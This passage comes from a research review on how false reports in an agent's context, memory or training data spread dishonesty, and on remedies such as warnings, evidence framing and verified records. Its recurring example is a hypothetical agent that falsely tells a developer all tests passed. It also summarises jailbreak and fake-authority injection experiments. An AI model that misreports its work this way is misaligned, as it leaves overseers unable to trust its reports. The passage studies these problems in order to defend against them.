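Bad conduct spread only weakly to other topics. When Gemini was asked to continue the conduct in the finance documents, 7 of its 154 coherent answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned, compared with none when the documents were presented as evidence. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction. With the sports documents, 11 of 22 answers were misaligned, but that is far too few answers to rely on. False billing reports are therefore most likely to affect later billing tasks.

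Presenting a record as evidence may not stop a model from repeating false claims that it can't check. Gemini can use general knowledge to recognize reckless financial advice, but the release agent can't use it to determine whether the tests ran. In a separate check, Liu and colleagues placed a verification code inside text that a system message marked as untrusted evidence. Gemini reported the code correctly in all 64 attempts in every such condition. It was right to do so because the code appeared nowhere else, but a model could report a false test result from its memory in the same way.

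### A simple feedback model

The effect of memory on later sessions can be illustrated with a simple formula:

p(next) = a + b·p(now)

Here p is the probability that a session leaves a false record in memory. The constant a is that probability when the previous session left no false record, and b is how much a false record from the previous session raises it. For example, with invented values of 0.01 for a and 0.5 for b, a session has a 1% chance of leaving a false record if the previous session left none and a 51% chance if it left one.

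Over many sessions, p settles at a constant value. Setting p(next) equal to p(now) gives p = a + b·p, so p = a/(1 − b). With a at 1%, p settles at 2% if b is 0.5 and at 10% if b is 0.9. The table shows how p changes from two starting points, a clean memory and a memory that a single false record has just entered.

| Sessions later | Clean start, b = 0.5 | Clean start, b = 0.9 | False record, b = 0.5 | False record, b = 0.9 |
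|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 51% | 91% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2% | 41% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 8.8% | 2% | 21% |

A high b makes false records more common in the long run, and each one takes much longer to fade. A short test could miss the long-run increase, because both clean memories have the same 1% rate after one session.

For one false record to produce another, the system has to retrieve it, the agent has to follow it, and the system has to save the new false report. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou make a similar division into exposure, generation and admission. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of retrieving a false record, retrieving it raises the chance of another false report by 70 percentage points, and the system saves 90% of false reports. Then b is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. For b to reach 0.9 with all three figures equal, each would have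 to be about 97%, so a value that high should be rare when only one record is involved.

Several features of a memory system push b up:

- **Narrow, repetitive work.** If every task concerns the same program, the system will keep retrieving the same false record.
- **Claims without evidence.** An agent is more likely to repeat "all 48 tests pass" if the record leaves out the tool messages that would contradict it.
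- **Lessons drawn from single sessions.** "A full run isn't needed" applies to many more tasks than a report about refunds does.
- **Records presented as examples.** This invites the agent to continue the conduct.
- **Weak checks before saving.** A check that relies on the agent's own claim of success lets every confident falsehood through.

Outside evidence lowers b. For example, if the program runs its tests automatically in every session and puts the result in the context, an old false report has much less influence on the new one.

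The formula is too simple in assuming that the effects of false records add up smoothly. The Bayesian account of many-shot learning predicts that a model may change little after the first few false answers and then change abruptly. If an agent's memory followed this pattern, it could have two stable states, one mostly honest and one mostly dishonest, and a batch of false records could move it from the first to the second. An attacker who can write to the memory could plant such a batch.

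Measuring b would be fairly easy. Researchers could give an agent two memories identical except for one false report, run the next session many times with each, and compare how often the agent saved another false report.

### When one agent reads another's words

Sharing a memory lets one false record reach several agents. If ten agents read the billing agent's summary, each can repeat it in its own words, and the next reader may treat the ten versions as ten confirmations. The tests of inherited sabotage suggest that most recent models don't readily continue another agent's misconduct, but the release agent can do damage just by accepting the report as true.

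*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's stated views change after it talks with another model, reads or does research. The model chose a side on a question, took part in one of these activities and then answered the question again. In two of the activities, it talked with a second model for up to ten rounds, either debating it or responding as it tried to persuade the first model. Those questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the other two activities, the model read long texts or did its own research, and the questions were political. The table shows how often four of the models changed sides.

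| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

Random variation between answers probably explains little of this, at least on the political questions, since GPT-5 changed sides only 1.7% of the time after doing research. The conversations seem to have had a larger effect than the reading, but the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

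The researchers also tested the models' actions by giving each model a task in which its choice of tool implied a position on the question. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases after a debate but changed its actions in 40.0%. When another model tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking an agent what it believes may therefore miss some of another agent's influence on it.

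Geng and colleagues show that one model's text can change another's positions and actions, but they don't show that dishonesty spreads between agents. The changes weren't dishonest, since it can be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing an argument, and most of these questions have no agreed answer. The second model also argued openly, whereas a shared memory usually contains bare claims. A closer test would give one agent another's history of false reports and check whether it began to misreport its own work.

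### When stored records become training data

A company may also use its agents' past sessions as training data. If the company has already trained the model on the billing agent's sessions, the dishonest habit may be in the weights, where deleting the agent's memory won't remove it.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. Llama 3.1 8B played a therapist in about 20,000 conversations with users played by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gave some users, called "biased", harmful views about their own situation. In one scenario, the user is a recovering alcoholic who badly wants a drink after work. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the therapist's replies. The researchers then trained Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. In a second version, they also used the 10,000 lowest-rated ones as examples to avoid.

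The trained models were tested on DeceptionBench, which tests for final answers that contradict what the model believes. Before training, Llama's deception rate was 26.9%.

| Share of biased users | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on high-rated conversations | 27.9% | 30.5% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| Low-rated conversations also used | 27.9% | 31.1% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 32.2% |

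Hu and colleagues emphasise that having 10% of users biased was enough to make the model more deceptive, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall trend. Their percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% is about five answers. The rate was also lower with 20% of users biased than with 10%. The rise to 36.5% when every user was biased is much stronger evidence that biased users make the model more deceptive.

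The likely cause is how the researchers chose the training data. A user who wants approval for a bad decision will tend to give high ratings to a therapist who approves of it, so those conversations end up in the training set. The billing agent's sessions could end up in a training set the same way. A developer who sees "all 48 tests pass" will probably rate the session highly, especially if the bug appears only weeks later. A company that trained on its best-rated sessions would then teach the next model to write false test reports.

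Training a model on wrong answers may also do more harm than putting them in its context. Models with wrong answers in their context mostly repeated those answers or made similar mistakes. But Llama apparently learned something broader when Hu and colleagues trained it on seriously wrong medical advice. Its deception rate across the whole test was 34.5%, compared with 22.2% after training on correct advice.

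Small amounts of such data can make some models less honest. The researchers mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary training data, at about 1% of the total. On questions that put the model under pressure to misstate facts, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score fell by 25% of its original value and Llama's by 8%. In further tests with larger shares of bad advice, both models' scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so a company that tested only its model's abilities would not notice that it had become less honest.

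## What can be changed in the context, without retraining?

In tests, a warning and a system message each almost eliminated the effect of a bad record. But those tests measured harmful replies and misaligned answers rather than lies. The evidence for several other sensible measures is weaker.

| Measure | What it changes | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Adds instructions around the record | Harmful replies from Claude 2.0 |
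| Marking the record as evidence | Tells the model how to treat the record | Misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Honest examples | Adds a competing pattern | Harmful replies, and sycophancy in small models |
| Leaving out assistant turns | Removes the record | Accuracy |
| Role and source labels | Shows who wrote each item | Misaligned answers from two models |
| Checks before saving to memory | Keeps false records out | Success on agent tasks |
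| Storing evidence and corrections | Lets a later reader check a claim | A recommendation with indirect support |

### Warnings

In 2024, Anil and colleagues added warnings to many-shot prompts aimed at Claude 2.0. In a paragraph before the examples, they told the model that it might face a trick question or a harmless one, asked it to reflect, and invited it to refuse. After the final question, they added a one-line reminder to reply only if this didn't conflict with the model's principles. With 205 harmful examples in the context, the share of harmful replies fell from 61% to 2%.

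They also tried preceding the examples with 20 exchanges in which Claude 2.0 had refused harmful questions. This only reduced the rate to 54%.

The paper isn't entirely clear about which requests these figures cover. Its main text gives them for requests about deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiment the average over the four categories at 205 examples was 59%, compared with 73% for deception alone. Either way, the requests were for harmful help and didn't test whether the model would lie.

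The inference account would predict the weak result for refusals. In the earlier example of a habitual liar, 20 true answers cancel only about 16 false ones, and it would take about 263 true answers to cancel 205 false ones. Anil and colleagues considered a defence impractical if it has to grow with the attack. A warning doesn't have to, at least at the lengths they tested.

This result is now mostly of historical interest, since Claude 2.0 dates from 2023. Anil and colleagues also left the warnings' effect on useful behaviour for future work, so the warnings may have made the model refuse harmless requests. Such refusals matter more for honesty because, although refusing is a good response to a request for disinformation, an agent that refuses to write a status report leaves the developer no better informed.

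A warning against dishonesty should therefore be more specific, such as an instruction to check every claim against the tool messages. Such instructions have had mixed results. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully stop errors from spreading in the addition test, and models often reused a draft even when it was labeled as wrong.

### Marking the record as evidence

Liu and colleagues tested a system message instructing Gemini 3.1 Pro to treat part of the user's message as untrusted evidence. That part contained reckless advice about finance or extreme sports and one of two attacks. The direct attack was a request to continue the pattern. The fake-authority attack was a claim that it overrode the system's instructions and that the advice was authoritative. They gave Gemini the same user messages with and without the system message.

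The researchers also ran a version with tags around the advice that marked it as untrusted data. The table shows the share of the 105 answers in each case that were misaligned.

| Attack and subject | No tags, no system message | Tags only | System message, with or without tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, finance | 53.3% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Direct, sports | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Fake authority, finance | 40.0% | 16.2% | 0% |
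| Fake authority, sports | 56.2% | 13.3% | 0% |

The tags barely affected the direct attack, but they seem to have weakened the fake-authority attack considerably. A label inside the prompt may therefore help a model resist a false claim of authority, but it is a poor substitute for an instruction in the system message.

According to Liu and colleagues, seeing no misbehavior in 105 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5%. If the rate were 3% and the answers were independent, an agent that wrote a hundred reports would have a 95% chance of producing at least one bad one.

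The system message didn't stop Gemini from using the text in the untrusted block, where it always found the verification code. Without the system message, an attack with instructions to report the code as invalid cut Gemini's success to 15 of 64 attempts.

The system message both describes where the text came from and gives Gemini a higher-ranking instruction, and the researchers note that their experiment can't separate these two effects. They also did not test attacks optimised against the defence, attacks spread over several turns, or an attacker who controls the system message. They recommend combining the defence with other protections, such as screening content and limiting which tools an agent can use.

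This result may not apply to dishonest records for two further reasons. The reckless advice was in a user's message, whereas a dishonest agent's false reports are in its own earlier turns. The system message also addresses imitation more directly than belief, so an agent might still repeat a false claim that it can't check.

### Honest examples

Examples of honest behavior can help too, but the evidence is uneven. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make three small open models less sycophantic. In most tests, a user suggested a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Some prompts began with three or eight examples of an assistant giving the correct answer despite the user's wrong suggestion. Others began with examples of an assistant agreeing with a user who was right.

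On average, such examples raised honesty by up to 11.7 percentage points and reduced sycophancy by up to 13.4. They did better than the three existing steering methods tested, but slightly worse than the researchers' own steering method, which achieved improvements of 13.5 and 15.4 points. These averages use the best setting for each model and set of questions, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The table shows the share of honest answers on one set, which contains claims about language tasks.

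| Examples in the prompt | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 54.9% | 42.0% |
| 3 of resisting a wrong user | 51.1% | 41.5% | 29.6% |
| 8 of resisting a wrong user | 24.4% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 3 of agreeing with a right user | 37.8% | 52.3% | 39.4% |
| 8 of agreeing with a right user | 24.4% | 61.0% | 39.4% |

Three examples of resistance doubled Gemma's honesty, but eight had no effect, and every kind of example made Llama less honest. Some baselines are also puzzling. On questions asking for feedback, Qwen's honesty without examples is 18.1% in the results for this method but about 57% in the results for other methods, although the condition seems to be the same. The best set of examples raised it to 74.3%, a gain of either 56 points or about 17, depending on which baseline is used.

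None of these prompts contained a dishonest history for the honest examples to counter. The closest evidence is still that 20 refusals had a weak effect on a long harmful record. Truthful examples did help Chinese models answer censored questions, but those models' dishonesty came from training rather than from the context.

A developer who adds honest examples should mark them as examples and keep them apart from the real conversation. If she inserts an invented confession among the agent's own turns, the agent may respond as if it had already told her the truth.

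### Leaving out the assistant's turns

The most direct remedy for a bad record is to remove it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares models that see the full conversation with models that see it without the assistant's earlier replies. The paper also looks for context pollution, in which an earlier reply has too much influence on a later one. It used GPT-5.2 to write the replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify them, and found context pollution in about 14% of turns across 150 conversations. In one case, a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused the new location with the old one.

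*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality:

P(correct | user turns, assistant turns) < P(correct | user turns)

When a user reveals a task gradually, the model's early replies rest on incomplete information, and on average it is less likely to be correct if it sees them. The paper cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which leaving those replies out recovered much of the lost accuracy. Seeing earlier replies wouldn't lower accuracy if the user asked the model to revise its last paragraph.

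*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a planted solution that is more like the status report. After the user sets out a complete problem, the researchers add an assistant turn that claims to have solved it, citing a "checked calculation" with a wrong result. The user then asks for the final answer. This would be a good test of deletion on dishonest records if the researchers also scored whether the model told the user that the earlier claim was false.

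### What deletion can hide

Deleting false turns from the context doesn't change what the user has already read. In the billing example, the developer has read three reports that all 48 tests passed. If her application deletes those reports, the agent may write, "I changed three files. I have not run the tests in this session." This is true, but it doesn't retract the earlier reports, because they are no longer in the agent's context.

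The developer might then object, "But you told me three times that they passed." The agent could sincerely but wrongly deny it, which would give her good reason to stop trusting the agent. She may also have passed the false result on to a colleague, who now needs a correction.

Deletion also removes evidence of a pattern. An agent that has invented three test results may have invented other things, but a developer who doesn't know about those results can't decide whether to review the rest of its work. A test that scores only the accuracy of the next answer wouldn't measure this loss of evidence.

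A safer approach is to keep the original conversation in a log outside the context and replace the false reports with a note in the system message. The note might read, "The assistant told the developer three times that all 48 tests passed. The log contains no test run. The developer has not been told." This gives the agent the facts it needs to correct itself without showing it three examples of the same false claim. A program should check the tool messages before adding the note, since an incorrect note would make an honest agent confess to something it hadn't done.

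*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface that would let users make some of these repairs themselves by correcting, pruning or reframing earlier turns. Correction is the best option when someone has already relied on a false statement, because pruning would remove the statement that needs correcting.

### Records that a later reader can check

Liu and colleagues advise developers to keep data separate from behaviour, and warn that merging assistant and tool messages into one block of text removes information about where each message came from. That information mattered for Grok but made little difference for Gemini, so labelling the source of each message isn't enough on its own.

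A label also can't show whether a claim is true. For that, the record needs the evidence behind the claim. Instead of "Fixed refunds. All 48 tests pass", the billing agent's memory could contain:

- Claim: refunds fixed.
- Evidence: edit to the refunds file, with a link to the tool message.
- Test run since that edit: none found.
- Written by: billing agent. Checked by: log-checking program.

An agent that retrieves this record has no passing result to repeat. Storing records this way is best treated as a recommendation, because the main argument for it is that it preserves what summaries tend to lose. Checking records before saving them has better support, since the agents Xiong and colleagues tested did best when they saved only correct work.

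Most real tasks don't come with a correct answer, but a program can still check many claims. Before saving "all 48 tests pass", it would look for a test run in the tool messages, make sure the run came after the last edit, and count the passes.

### Repairing the status report

The developer is about to release the billing program, so she should first have her application run the tests and put the result in the context. This is more reliable than any prompt wording, because the agent no longer has to choose between making an unsupported claim and admitting that it has no result. Even if all 48 tests now pass, the agent still needs to admit that its three earlier reports were false when it made them.

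Next, she could add a system message: "Treat earlier assistant messages as unverified. For every result you report, name the tool message that supports it. Correct any earlier statement that has no support." This combines a warning with evidence framing and asks for a correction instead of a refusal. The agent's report might then read, "All 48 tests passed in the run that just finished. My three earlier reports that they passed were false because I had not run the tests."

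If the agent still defends its earlier reports, she should start a new session with the files, the tool messages and the note about what it told her. There is indirect evidence that this helps, since models in the pigeonholing tests got questions wrong that they could answer in a new conversation. If the application would load the false reports from memory into the new session, she has to correct the memory first.

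Correcting the original report isn't enough if other records depend on it, as they did in the three-session example. If each record names its sources, a program can find all the dependent records. The developer should withdraw the lesson that small edits don't need a full test run, and attach a correction to each false report so that the system retrieves the two together.
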